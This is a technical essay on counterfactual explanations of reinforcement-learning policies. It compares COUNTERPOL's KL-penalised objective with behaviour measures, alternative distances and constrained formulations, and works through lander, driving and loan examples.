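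A target for each episode's return can also produce a quite different policy from a target for the average return. In the landing, firing always gives a return 150 points above or below 50, and coasting gives one 175 points away. The policy that comes closest to 50 in each episode therefore fires every time, and its average return is 125.

Ávila Pires and colleagues cover other objectives that may suit explanation better, including the average over the worst fraction of episodes, known as conditional value-at-risk, and the average shortfall below a threshold. With the first, an engineer could ask for the smallest change that raises the average over the worst tenth of landings from −125 to −112.5. The answer is to fire with probability 0.95, so that hard crashes make up only half of that tenth. One could also limit the probability of a bad outcome.

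### The same return from different behaviour

A better summary of the returns still wouldn't show which behaviour should change. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, collect cases from robot control in which very different policies earn similar returns. Controllers that can only switch a motor fully on or fully off match conventional ones on standard benchmarks, but they can damage real hardware. Simple oscillators that use no sensor input are competitive with learned walking policies, and they keep working when the sensors become noisy, while the learned policies get much worse.

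Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that even separate training runs of the same algorithm can end with similar returns but different behaviour and different ways of failing. They measure the difference in behaviour by comparing the action probabilities of pairs of runs over the states that the trained policies visit. By changing the training method, they reduced this difference by up to a factor of 100 across 18 control tasks while performance stayed competitive. Behaviour could therefore vary a great deal without much effect on the return. Dadashi and colleagues give an extreme example with two states, in which two policies choose differently in both states but have the same expected return from each.

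COUNTERPOL's closeness penalty favours whichever change in behaviour moves the return with the smallest departure from the original policy. Someone who wants to know why the lander drifts to the right may therefore get an answer about its speed of descent. Deshmukh and colleagues also suggest using lower target returns to make an agent "unlearn" a skill. This has the same problem, because the agent's return can fall without the agent losing that skill.

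### A behaviour as the target

Rachum and colleagues propose targeting the behaviour itself. One of their examples is a music service that works well except that it answers a tenth of all requests with *The Final Countdown*. There is nothing wrong with the song, so the explanation needs to address how often the service plays it rather than any single choice.

They define a behaviour measure as any function m that assigns a number m(π) to each policy π, with a larger number for a policy that shows the behaviour more strongly. The definition is based on four properties, which they take from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of behaviour as a disposition. A warehouse robot's tendency to drive too fast towards people has all four. It is action-based because it consists of choosing to speed up, recurring because it happens in many separate episodes, and graded because the robot may do it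 more or less often and at different speeds. It is also scoped, meaning that only some situations and actions count, in this case those in which the robot moves towards a person.

The measures they recommend average some function of the action probabilities over a fixed set of observations, which are the inputs the agent receives. To measure tailgating, for example, one gathers observations in which the car is close behind another and averages the probability of doing anything other than slowing down. Such a measure depends only on the policy's outputs, so it can't distinguish policies that act identically but rely on different features of the input. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) showed in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that such policies exist.

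To adapt COUNTERPOL, Rachum and colleagues replace the expected return with m and the target return with a target level m*. The counterfactual policy is then the π that minimises

|m(π) − m*| + k · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Unlike J, m can be computed without rollouts, by feeding the fixed observations through the network and reading off the probabilities. Its gradient can then be computed by ordinary differentiation, without the noise of sampled episodes. The closeness penalty still has to be averaged over states, but recorded states would be enough. Not every behaviour measure has these advantages, because they depend on the observations being fixed and the definition is broad enough to include J.

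### Six scenes on a motorway

The worked example is a driving simulation called HighJax, an existing environment rewritten to make behaviours easy to measure and differentiate. The agent drives on a four-lane road with fifty other vehicles. At each step it can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. It earns up to 0.4 points per step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping right. If it collides, it loses 1 point and the episode ends.

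During training, the agent first learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. After about four million steps, it began to drive faster and crash more often. Its return still improved because the extra reward for speed outweighed the collisions, so the return alone would not have shown that crashes had increased.

To measure collisions, Rachum and colleagues picked six observations, each from two steps before a crash. The agent had moved left in two, moved right in two, and sped up in two. Both times it sped up, the car was in the right-hand lane with another vehicle close ahead. The collision measure is the average probability, over the six observations, of the action that led to the crash.

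Rachum and colleagues then describe what a counterfactual policy might show. To lower the measure from 0.7 to 0.1, the agent would shift probability from speeding up to slowing down when a vehicle is close ahead, and would otherwise drive much as before. This example is hypothetical, since they analyse the adaptation but do not run it.

The result may not look like this. Suppose that in one of the scenes the agent speeds up with probability 0.7, moves left with probability 0.2 and slows down with probability 0.1. If the probability of speeding up has to fall to 0.1, the KL divergence is smallest when the other two probabilities grow in proportion, to 0.6 and 0.3. The agent now mostly moves left, possibly into another car, but this doesn't affect the measure, which counts only speeding up in that scene. A network's shared parameters would change the exact numbers, but nothing in the objective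 favours slowing down over moving left.

Measuring behaviour in scenes the user has chosen saves rollouts, but it also limits what the explanation can reveal, because the user has already named the actions and the scenes. With a target return, the environment determines which actions matter, so the search can discover something the user didn't know. If the policy could set its probabilities separately in every scene, a request to speed up less in certain scenes would produce little more than a policy that speeds up less in those scenes. The user would learn mainly from what else changes because the scenes share a network, and from what happens to crashes and returns when someone runs the altered policy.

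### Choosing the observations

Rachum and colleagues see the choice of observations as the main difficulty, and they use overtaking as an example. One policy may pull out 20 metres behind the car ahead and another at 10 metres. A measure built on the 20-metre scene gives the second policy a misleadingly low score, even though both overtake. They suggest borrowing measures that allow for such variation from research on collections of diverse policies, or using learned representations that place equivalent situations close together.

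Policies also differ in the situations they encounter. Training does little to shape a policy's choices in situations it never encounters, so its probabilities there may be arbitrary. For a counterfactual policy, this could happen during the search, since a car that has learned to keep its distance may no longer encounter anything close to the six scenes. Rachum and colleagues propose reweighting the observations using estimates of how often a policy visits them, or computing worst-case bounds. Reweighting would make the calculation depend on the environment again, even if it used recorded data instead of new rollouts.

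Finally, overtaking takes several actions at different times: moving left, speeding up and moving back. A good measure has to combine them. Rachum and colleagues suggest defining each part as a small behaviour and linking the parts with a formal logic of time order, or letting an algorithm find recurring parts in recorded sequences of actions. They have tried none of these remedies on a behaviour measure, and they expect the resulting measures to be far more complicated than an average over six scenes.

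## What it means to stay close to the original

When many policies meet a target, the closeness penalty selects one, so a different measure of closeness can select a different policy and give a different explanation of the same agent. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with grades and exam scores. Measuring closeness between policies requires choosing how to compare action probabilities within a state and how much each state should count.

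### One decision, three answers

Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The original policy picks each with probability 1/3, so its expected return is 0.5, and the target return is 0.7. Many policies have an expected return of 0.7. One takes the best action 70% of the time and the worst 30%. Another takes the best action 40% of the time and the middle one 60%. Which policy is closest to the original depends on the distance measure.

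Total variation distance is the easiest to work out, because it is the amount of probability that has to move. Moving probability from the worst action to the best gains 1 point per unit moved, while any other upward move gains only 0.5. The smallest change that gains 0.2 is therefore to move 0.2 from the worst action to the best. The best action then has probability 0.533, the middle action stays at 0.333, and the worst falls to 0.133.

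KL divergence has two directions. COUNTERPOL uses forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), which weights the log ratios by the original policy's probabilities. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π₀), weights them by the new policy's probabilities.

To minimise forward KL, we need probabilities that add up to 1 and an average reward of 0.7. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns these two conditions into an equation for each action a with reward r(a):

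π₀(a)/π(a) = μ − c · r(a)

Here μ and c are unknown constants. Multiplying both sides by π(a) and adding over the actions gives 1 = μ − 0.7c. Substituting for μ, we get

π(a) = π₀(a) / (1 − c(r(a) − 0.7))

The probabilities add up to 1 when c is about 1.38. They also add up to 1 when c is 0, but that gives the original policy, which misses the target. With the first value, the three denominators are 0.585, 1.276 and 1.967, and the probabilities are 0.569, 0.261 and 0.169.

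For reverse KL, the same method gives exponential weighting:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(η · r(a))

where η is a constant that we choose to meet the target. Since the rewards are evenly spaced and the original is uniform, the probabilities are in the ratio x² : x : 1, with x = exp(η/2). An average of 0.7 requires 0.3x² − 0.2x − 0.7 = 0, so x is about 1.90, and the probabilities are 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154.

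| Closest policy under | Best action | Middle action | Worst action | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.569 | 0.261 | 0.169 | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.236 |
| Reverse KL | 0.554 | 0.292 | 0.154 | 0.132 | 0.124 | 0.221 |
| Total variation | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.149 | 0.128 | 0.200 |

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) derives both KL formulas for a slightly different problem, in which a policy maximises its expected reward minus a weighted KL divergence. It also shows that AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, approximately follows the forward formula when it divides its search among possible moves, although its designers had arrived at their search rule by hand.

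According to total variation, the agent's only fault is that it takes the worst action in cases where it should take the best. According to forward KL, it also takes the middle action too often. Reverse KL gives the same two faults, but the second is smaller. I would not conclude much about the middle action from this, because under each measure the furthest of the three policies is less than a fifth further from the original than the closest.

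The difference between total variation distance and KL divergence matters more when there are many decisions. Turning a 50–50 choice into 51–49 has a total variation distance of 0.01 and a KL divergence of 0.0002. Turning it into 60–40 has a total variation distance of 0.1 and a KL divergence of 0.02. The second change is ten times as large, but its KL divergence is a hundred times as large. Because the first small change to any such decision adds very little KL divergence, KL favours many small changes over one large one, while total variation favours putting the whole change wherever it gains the most.

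### An original that rarely varies

The direction of KL matters most when the original policy is close to deterministic, as well-trained policies often are. Suppose an episode has two separate decisions, A and B, each with a good action worth 1 point and a bad one worth 0. The original policy takes the good action at A in one episode in a thousand, and at B in half of them. Its expected return is 0.501, and the target is 0.901.

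| Policy | Probability of the good action at A | Probability of the good action at B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| Closest under forward KL | 0.168 | 0.733 |
| Closest under reverse KL | 0.008 | 0.893 |

Using forward KL suggests that the agent is overlooking an option at A and should try an action it almost never takes. Using reverse KL suggests that A is fine and the agent hesitates too much at B. Total variation doesn't favor either explanation, because the distance is 0.4 however the 0.4 is divided between the two decisions.

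Forward KL allows the change at A because it weights the good action there by its original probability, 0.001, however common that action becomes. Nearly all the divergence comes from the bad action, which adds about 0.18 as its probability falls from 0.999 to 0.832. Reverse KL weights the good action by its new probability, so the same change would add about 0.86 (0.168 × ln(168)) for that action alone.

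If the original policy is fully deterministic, every counterfactual policy is infinitely far from it under reverse KL. Forward KL can still be used, but it depends only on how likely the new policy is to take the original's action. If that probability is 0.6, the divergence is ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51, however the new policy divides the remaining probability among other actions. For a lander that always fires its main engine at a certain height, coasting and firing sideways are equally close replacements. Deshmukh and colleagues assume stochastic policies and acknowledge that this assumption does not always hold.

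Under forward KL, the new policy can't completely drop any action the original sometimes takes. People often call forward KL "mode-covering", because it keeps some probability on every peak of a distribution, and reverse KL "mode-seeking", because it may settle on one peak. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) shows that this intuition can mislead. It compares two ways of training a language model further: imitating examples, which minimises forward KL from the optimal policy, and reinforcement learning, which minimises reverse KL. By that intuition, reinforcement learning should make a model forget more of what it knew, but the experiments showed the opposite. In a simplified model with bell curves, imitation could cause less forgetting if the starting policy had one peak, while reinforcement learning caused less if it had several. These divergences are measured against an optimal policy rather than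 an original one, so the result doesn't transfer directly to counterfactual policies. It does suggest working out how each direction of KL affects a particular policy instead of relying on the label.

### Which states count

So far each decision has come up once per episode. A real agent passes through many states, and two policies pass through different ones. Deshmukh and colleagues run a number of episodes with the altered policy, compute the forward KL in the state visited at each step, and average it over all steps.

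Suppose a lander first chooses whether to approach from the left or the right and then takes nine more steps. The original policy goes left with probability 0.9 and the altered policy with probability 0.1. The KL divergence of this choice is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. After going left, the altered policy has a divergence of 1 from the original at each of the nine steps, but after going right it flies exactly like the original.

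The altered policy goes left in only a tenth of its episodes, so its changes on the left add an average of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 per episode to the closeness penalty. Averaged over the original policy's episodes, the same changes would add 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the altered policy almost never went left, it could do anything there and add almost nothing to the penalty. An engineer who started both policies from the same position on the left would then see a large difference that the penalty barely reflected.

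The converse problem arises in states that only the altered policy reaches. The penalty keeps the altered policy close to the original's action probabilities there, which may be arbitrary.

Dividing by the number of steps also makes a large early change count less the longer the episode lasts. The choice of side contributes 0.18 to the average in a ten-step episode and 0.0035 in a 500-step one. If all episodes have the same length, this only rescales the weight k. But in *CartPole*, the length depends on how well the agent balances the pole, so a drastic early push counts ten times as much if the pole falls after 50 steps as it does if the pole stays up for 500.

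Deshmukh and colleagues treat the visited states as fixed when they estimate the gradient of the penalty, so the penalty does not push the policy towards longer episodes or different states. But once the policy has moved away from a state for other reasons, the penalty no longer discourages changes to its behaviour there.

A more principled alternative is to compare whole episodes. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. When we divide the episode's probability under the original policy by its probability under the altered one, the environment's factors cancel, because both policies act in the same environment. The logarithm of the ratio is then a sum over the actions, and averaging it over the original's episodes gives

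KL(episodes of π₀ ‖ episodes of π) = E over π₀'s episodes of Σₜ KL(π₀(·|sₜ) ‖ π(·|sₜ))

Adding up the forward KL over the original policy's episodes gives the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions of episodes. This divergence measures how strongly, on average, a recording of the original policy indicates that it came from the original rather than the altered policy. For the lander it is 1.76 + 8.1 = 9.86. COUNTERPOL's average for the same two policies is (1.76 + 0.9)/10, or about 0.27.

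If we swap the two policies everywhere, we get the reverse KL between episodes, which sums the reverse KL at each state over the altered policy's episodes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same connection in language model training, where the direction of KL determines whether the samples come from a fixed reference or from the policy being trained. COUNTERPOL uses the forward KL at each state but takes the states from the altered policy, so its penalty matches neither divergence between episodes.

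This combination is convenient because the search already has to run the altered policy to estimate its return. But one could also record a set of the original policy's episodes once and reuse them throughout the search. The penalty would then apply to the states the original visits, which seems better suited to explaining the original. It would not constrain the altered policy in states the original never reaches.

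### Probabilities, parameters and visible behaviour

COUNTERPOL changes a network's parameters but penalises changes in its action probabilities. Penalising changes in the parameters would be simpler, but there is good evidence that it would preserve less of the original network. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measure of change that predicts how much a network forgets when it learns something new.

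In their most controlled experiment, they trained a small network to sort images of handwritten digits into odd and even and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, in several ways, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different output distributions were equally accurate, much as many policies can have the same return. The table shows how well each measure predicted this decline, where an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

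| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in parameters, three versions | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two versions | 0.52 and 0.55 |

Some networks forgot little even though their parameters changed a lot, while others forgot a lot after only small changes. To test whether KL divergence mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully accurate labelling with the smallest divergence from the original network. Training on that labelling caused less forgetting than any other method they tried. The relationship between forward KL and forgetting was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71.

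This supports COUNTERPOL's choice of forward KL over a distance between parameters. The support is indirect because these models gave one answer per input rather than acting over many steps, and they preserved accuracy on other tasks rather than a style of behaviour.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy gradient training favours nearby policies even without a closeness penalty. If every attempt either succeeds or fails, under certain technical conditions the training converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point. For example, suppose a policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the last one fails. The closest policy that always succeeds drops the failing action and scales up the others to 0.667 and 0.333. Under forward KL, that policy is infinitely far away. COUNTERPOL therefore adds a forward KL penalty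 to a kind of search that already favours policies with a small reverse KL. The theorem covers only policies that always succeed, so we can't use it to predict where the search ends up for an intermediate target.

Similar action probabilities do not guarantee similar visible behaviour, though Deshmukh and colleagues describe their changes as leaving a policy's general behaviour intact. Suppose two *CartPole* policies have a total variation distance of 0.01 in every state. Even if their random draws are linked so that they agree as often as possible, the chance that they choose the same actions for all 500 steps is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The differences are usually harmless, because a good controller corrects small deviations. But a difference at a decisive moment, such as the lander's choice of side, can make the rest of the episode look completely different.

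A large difference in action probabilities can also have no visible effect. When the pole is nearly upright, one policy might push left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The KL divergence is again 1.76, but if both policies correct themselves a moment later, an onlooker sees a cart jittering under an upright pole in either case. The single-episode distances of Dong and colleagues and Lally and colleagues have the same problem, since they also compare actions rather than their results.

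### Counting the decisions that change

A policy whose probabilities have all shifted slightly is hard to describe, even if it is very close to the original. For an explanation in words, it may be better to change a few decisions and leave the rest unchanged. Verma and colleagues ask for this sparsity in counterfactuals for classifiers. Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues (2025) build it into the distance in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, where "strategy" means policy.

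Their method starts from a policy that leads to a bad outcome too often. The counterfactual strategy is the closest policy that keeps the probability of that outcome at or below a chosen limit. This is almost the same problem as before, because if the bad outcome earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the outcome's probability is the expected return, and the limit is a target return that the new policy may fall below.

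To measure closeness, they compute the total variation distance in every state and combine these numbers in three ways:

- the number of states in which the policy changed at all
- the average change over all states
- the largest change in any state

The overall distance is a weighted sum of the three, and they normally give each a weight of 1.

Their example is a client who applies for a loan and gives up easily. The client sends in the form without asking for advice. In 5% of cases the form contains an error, and this client then always gives up sooner or later. In the other 95%, the bank grants half of the applications straight away and sends the other half back for rework. At that point the client quits with probability 0.7. If the client resubmits instead, the bank rejects the application one time in five. With q as the probability of quitting at the rework stage, the probability of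 ending without a loan is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × (q + 0.2(1 − q))

For q = 0.7 this is 0.411. The client wants it to be at most 0.2, and lowering q to 0.14 is enough. The counterfactual strategy therefore changes one decision by 0.56 and leaves the others unchanged. The explanation is that the client misses out mostly by giving up when the bank asks for changes.

The largest change, 0.56, could be a little smaller, though Kobialka and colleagues note that no valid strategy keeps every change below 0.51. A client can lower it by also quitting less often after an error and after a consultation.

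| Strategy | Decisions changed | Average change | Largest change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit less at the rework stage | 1 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.70 |
| Quit less at three stages | 3 | about 0.38 | about 0.51 | about 3.9 |

If only the largest change counted, the client would get advice about three stages, two of which rarely come up. With all three measures, the single change scores much better, mainly because each additional changed decision adds a full point to the penalty, however small the change is.

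These distances also differ from COUNTERPOL's average in weighting every state equally, however often the policy visits it. A change in a rarely visited state adds as much to the distance as a change in a common one but usually does less to reach the target, so the method tends to leave rare states unchanged. Under COUNTERPOL's average, changes in states that the altered policy seldom visits add almost nothing. Equal weighting is probably better for a short explanation, though it could hide a serious fault that matters only in rare situations.

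### Finding the closest policy exactly

Kobialka and colleagues assume that all the environment's probabilities are known, so they can write the problem as equations instead of running episodes. The unknowns include the new policy's action probabilities, π(a|s), and the probability of eventually reaching the bad outcome from each state, p(s). The two are linked by

p(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) p(s′)

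where P(s′|s, a) is the environment's probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. In words, the risk in a state is the average risk in the states that may follow it. Further constraints keep the risk at the start below the limit and fix the actions that are not under the user's control, such as the bank's decisions. A yes-or-no variable for each state records whether the policy changed there, so that the solver can count the changes.

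The equation multiplies two unknowns, π(a|s) and p(s′), which makes the problem a quadratic program. Kobialka and colleagues prove that the program has a solution exactly when a counterfactual strategy exists, and that this solution has the smallest possible distance from the original. COUNTERPOL, however, stops once the estimated return is near enough to the target, and it cannot guarantee that no closer policy would also have been sufficient.

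They also prove that the program is generally not convex. A blend of two valid solutions can break the constraints, and a solver that only moves downhill can miss the minimum, so it may have to search many separate regions to be sure of finding it. They conclude that no efficient algorithm exists for the problem, but this goes further than the proof, because a problem with a non-convex formulation can still be easy to solve in another form. They leave a closer study of the problem's complexity to future work.

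The experiments used models learned from four sets of records. GrepS covers customers of a service that tests programming skills. BPIC12 and BPIC17 cover loan applications at a bank. The fourth set contains listening sessions from Spotify, where the bad outcome was a session of fewer than 15 songs. Each model was tested with ten randomly generated original policies and eleven limits between 0.0001 and 1. The solver had one processor core and 30 minutes for each problem.

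| Data | Average number of states | Solved | No solution exists | Out of time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrepS | 64 | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0.01 s |
| BPIC12 | 129 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 s |
| BPIC17 | 158 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 s |
| Spotify, smallest models | 5,703 | 710 | 388 | 2 | 56 s |
| Spotify, largest models | 14,860 | 700 | 100 | 300 | 494 s |

The method is practical for models with about a hundred states. For one BPIC12 policy, it lowered the probability of a bad outcome from 0.64 to 0.09, and the program printed the changes as instructions. One instruction was to raise the probability of a follow-up call about the offer after a cancellation to 0.89.

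The Spotify results look better than they are. The solver finished 700 problems at every model size, but these were trivial cases with limits of 0.4 or more that took it seconds. The hard problems, 200 at each of the ten model sizes, had limits of 0.2 and 0.3. At the three smallest sizes, the solver found a provably closest policy for 10, 7 and 3 of them and proved that most of the others had no solution. It found no closest policies at the other seven sizes, and it ran out of time on nearly all the remaining problems. More computing power would help somewhat, and so would accepting any valid policy within a chosen distance, an option that Kobialka and colleagues also define. But even a coarse grid over the eight state variables of *Lunar Lander* would soon have far more than 15,000 states.

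### Several policies at nearly the same distance

A single closest policy can suggest that there is only one way to reach the target. Kobialka and colleagues therefore extend the method to produce several counterfactual strategies that differ from one another. After finding one, they solve the problem again with an added reward for diversity, which is twice the determinant of a matrix. Each entry of the matrix is 1/(1 + x), where x is the summed change between two strategies over all states. For two strategies the determinant is

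1 − 1/(1 + x)²

This is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if x is 1, and it approaches 1 as they move apart. The reward therefore encourages a clear difference but soon adds little for moving further from the original.

They generated three strategies for each problem in the GrepS and bank data. Each new strategy changed some decisions that the earlier ones had left alone, but differed only slightly in its distance from the original. The choice of strategies was widest for limits in the middle of the range. Someone who saw only the closest strategy would learn one way to avoid the bad outcome, and might wrongly conclude that the decisions it left alone didn't matter.

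## How reaching the target trades off against staying close

Kobialka and colleagues treat the target as a limit that every candidate policy has to respect. COUNTERPOL instead adds the gap between return and target to k times the KL divergence, so a policy that misses the target can still have the lowest total if it stays close enough to the original. Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge the danger, which is that the closeness penalty can hold the policy near the original and keep it from reaching the target. If the original policy stays fixed as the reference, one can work out exactly when this happens. (COUNTERPOL replaces its reference at intervals to get around the problem.)

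### The smallest distance for each return

For any return r, let d(r) be the smallest KL divergence from the original at which a policy can have that expected return:

d(r) = min KL(π₀ ‖ π) over all policies π with J(π) = r

The curve of d against r is the return–distance frontier. It is zero at the original policy's return and positive everywhere else. No policy lies below it, and the counterfactual policy for a given target lies on the curve at that return. Mihalj (2019), in *Penalty methods in constrained optimization*, calls the general version of this curve the "primal value function", which is the best value of an objective as the constraint shifts.

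Suppose an agent makes a single choice between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0, and the original policy takes each half the time. A policy that takes the better action with probability p has an expected return of p. There is only one policy for each return, so the frontier is simply that policy's divergence from the original:

d(p) = −½ ln(4p(1 − p))

Raising the return from 0.5 to 0.6 costs 0.02 in KL divergence, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 costs 0.29. The slope of the frontier gives the cost per unit of return at each point:

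d′(p) = (p − 0.5) / (p(1 − p))

At a return of 0.8 the slope is 0.3/0.16 = 1.875.

Problems with more actions or states usually have no formula this short, but solving for the closest policy also gives the slope of the frontier. Mihalj shows that this slope equals the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, apart from its sign. In the earlier three-action example, that multiplier was the constant c, so the frontier has a slope of about 1.38 at the target of 0.7.

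### How large k can be

With a target of 0.8, the two-action agent's counterfactual policy minimises

|p − 0.8| + k · d(p)

Below the target, a small increase in p reduces the gap by the same amount and raises the penalty by k · d′(p) times that amount. The increase is therefore worthwhile as long as k · d′(p) is less than 1. Since d′(p) grows with p, this condition is hardest to meet at the target, 0.8, where it requires k to be below 1/1.875, or about 0.533. For any k up to that threshold, the policy reaches the target and stops there, because going further would increase both the gap and the penalty.

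Above the threshold, the policy stops where k · d′(p) = 1. With k = 1 this gives p − 0.5 = p(1 − p), so p² = 0.5 and p is 0.707. With k = 2, p is only 0.618.

Squaring the gap removes this threshold. The benefit of a small increase in p is 2(0.8 − p) per unit, which falls to zero as p approaches 0.8, while the added penalty stays near 1.875k per unit, so the policy stops short of 0.8 for every positive k.

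| k | Return with the absolute gap | Return with the squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.800 | 0.791 |
| 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.738 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.644 |
| 0.533 | 0.800 | 0.639 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.597 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.559 |

A graph with return on the horizontal axis and distance on the vertical axis shows this without calculus. Points with the same total form a tent with its peak above the target and sides with a slope of 1/k. The minimum is where the tent, raised from below, first touches the frontier. A steep tent touches it at the peak, and so at the target, while a shallow one touches it on the side facing the original policy. Squaring the gap turns the tent into a dome with a flat top, which always touches a rising curve to one side of the peak. Mihalj draws a similar picture for squared penalties, with a parabola in place of the dome.

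Optimisation theory has studied this difference. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* calls a penalty exact if a single minimisation with a suitable finite weight can solve the constrained problem. It states that, under certain conditions, an absolute-value penalty is exact for any weight above the largest Lagrange multiplier. Dividing COUNTERPOL's objective by k puts a weight of 1/k on the gap, so the condition becomes 1/k > 1.875, which is the same threshold. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) explains why smooth penalties are generally not exact. A smooth gap term is flat at the target, so the total can be flat there only if the distance is too, which for policies normally happens only at the original policy.

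Deshmukh and colleagues define the return term with an ℓp norm. Because the expected return is a single number, and every ℓp norm of a single number is its absolute value, COUNTERPOL penalizes the absolute gap for every p. This makes it an exact penalty. Wachter and colleagues squared the gap in their classifier version, which is why they had to keep raising the weight λ.

A policy that stops short of the target is still on the frontier, because any policy with the same return and a smaller divergence would have a lower total and would have been chosen instead. With k = 1, the result is the closest policy with a return of 0.707, so it is the correct counterfactual for a target of 0.707. Someone who mistakes it for the counterfactual for 0.8 will underestimate how much the agent would have to change, since its divergence is 0.09 and reaching 0.8 requires 0.22.

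### The units of k

KL divergence has no units, but return has the same units as the rewards. The weight k is therefore an amount of return per unit of KL divergence, and a value that works in one environment is little help in choosing one for another. Rachum and colleagues list the need to tune k for each domain among the method's limitations, and the values Deshmukh and colleagues used ranged from 1 to 100,000.

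In the simplified landing, the frontier's slope at the target of 100 is only 0.0089 per point, because always firing and always coasting differ by 250 points. The threshold for k is therefore 112.5, well above the value of 10 used in that example. Dividing every reward by 100 leaves the task and the best policy unchanged but lowers the threshold to 1.125, which makes k = 10 far too large. The policy then stops at a firing probability of 0.747, which corresponds to 62 points on the original scale instead of 100.

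More distant targets need a smaller k because the frontier gets steeper. For the two-action agent, the threshold is 2.4 for a target of 0.6, 0.225 for 0.9 and 0.02 for 0.99. No positive k is small enough to reach a target of 1, where the forward KL divergence is infinite.

Two targets the same number of points away can also have different thresholds for k. Lowering the landing's average from 50 to 0 only requires k to be at most 312.5. With k = 200, the downward search would reach its target of 0, while the upward search would stop at about 89 instead of 100. This agent is easier to damage than to improve, but part of the difference an engineer would see when comparing the two policies would come from the upward policy's failure to reach its target.

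### When the first steps are the most expensive

So far the frontier has got steeper all the way from the original to the target. This always happens with a single decision, because the return is a weighted average of the rewards and KL divergence is a convex function of the probabilities. Over several steps, the return depends on products of probabilities, so the frontier can get less steep in places.

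Suppose an agent makes three choices per episode and earns a reward of 1 only if it gets all three right. It sees which choice it is on but not whether the earlier ones were right. The original policy gets each choice right with probability 0.1, so its expected return is 0.001. The target return is 0.343, and the closest policy that reaches it gets each choice right with probability 0.7. The KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over the three choices, is 0.794.

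Early improvements help very little here, because getting one choice right more often rarely matters if the other two usually go wrong. The frontier's slope rises to about 5.8 at a return of 0.004, then falls to 1.94 at the target.

With k = 0.4, the policy at the target has a total of 0.4 × 0.794 = 0.318, which is lower than the original's 0.342, so the target is worth reaching. But a search that starts at the original and only moves downhill gets stuck at a return of about 0.0013, where the next step would raise the total. The search gets past the steep stretch only if k is below about 0.17. For k between 0.43 and 0.51, the policy at the target has a lower total than its neighbours, but staying near the original gives an even lower one.

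Zhou and Lange (2011), in *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation*, state that above the threshold weight the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if the objective is convex, the equality constraints are linear and a further technical condition holds. Without convexity, and under extra conditions, they guarantee only that a solution of the constrained problem is a local minimum of the penalised one. The problem is not convex when a neural network acts over hundreds of steps, so checking the slope at the target cannot show that a search will reach it.

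### Penalty or constraint

One can avoid choosing k by making the target a constraint:

minimise KL(π₀ ‖ π) subject to J(π) = target

This form matches the word "minimal" because its solution is the smallest change that achieves a stated result, and the user only has to specify that result. COUNTERPOL's penalty form has the same solution when k is small enough. Otherwise, its solution is the smallest change that achieves a different return from the one requested.

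A solver for the constrained form can also report that no solution exists when the target is impossible, such as 150 points in the simplified landing. Kobialka and colleagues' solver did this for many of their problems. The penalised search instead returns a policy that falls short, and a user who sees only that policy can't tell whether the target is impossible or k is too large.

The other constrained form fixes the distance and asks for the best return:

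maximise J(π) subject to KL(π₀ ‖ π) ≤ budget

Trust-region training works this way, with the current policy as the reference. For the two-action agent, a budget of 0.1 allows a return of 0.713, and a return of 0.8 needs a budget of 0.223. Where the frontier rises steadily, both constrained forms give points on the same curve, one by fixing the return and the other by fixing the distance. A budget would help someone who wants to know how much better an agent could do without changing much or, if the return is minimised instead, how badly a small change could hurt it. But few people can picture what a KL divergence of 0.1 means for a lander's flight, whereas a return of 100 has a meaning in the environment.

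The constrained form is harder to solve with rollouts, which is a fair reason to use a penalty. A compromise is to start with a large k and lower it until the policy meets the target. Zhou and Lange's algorithm does something equivalent for a class of statistical problems. It starts at the unconstrained solution, which corresponds to the original policy, and tracks how the solution changes as the weight on the constraints grows. They recommend looking at the whole path as well as its end. In one example, the solution starts as 100 scattered data points and gradually becomes a smooth arch as the concavity constraint gets more weight. For an agent, the path would be a series of policies with returns between the original's and the target, and it could show which behaviour changes first.

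### The same two terms without a target

Developers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning often use an objective with the same two ingredients. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) writes it as maximising

E[reward] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a reference model, often the model before fine-tuning. The weight β does the job of k, but the divergence is reverse KL, and there is no target.

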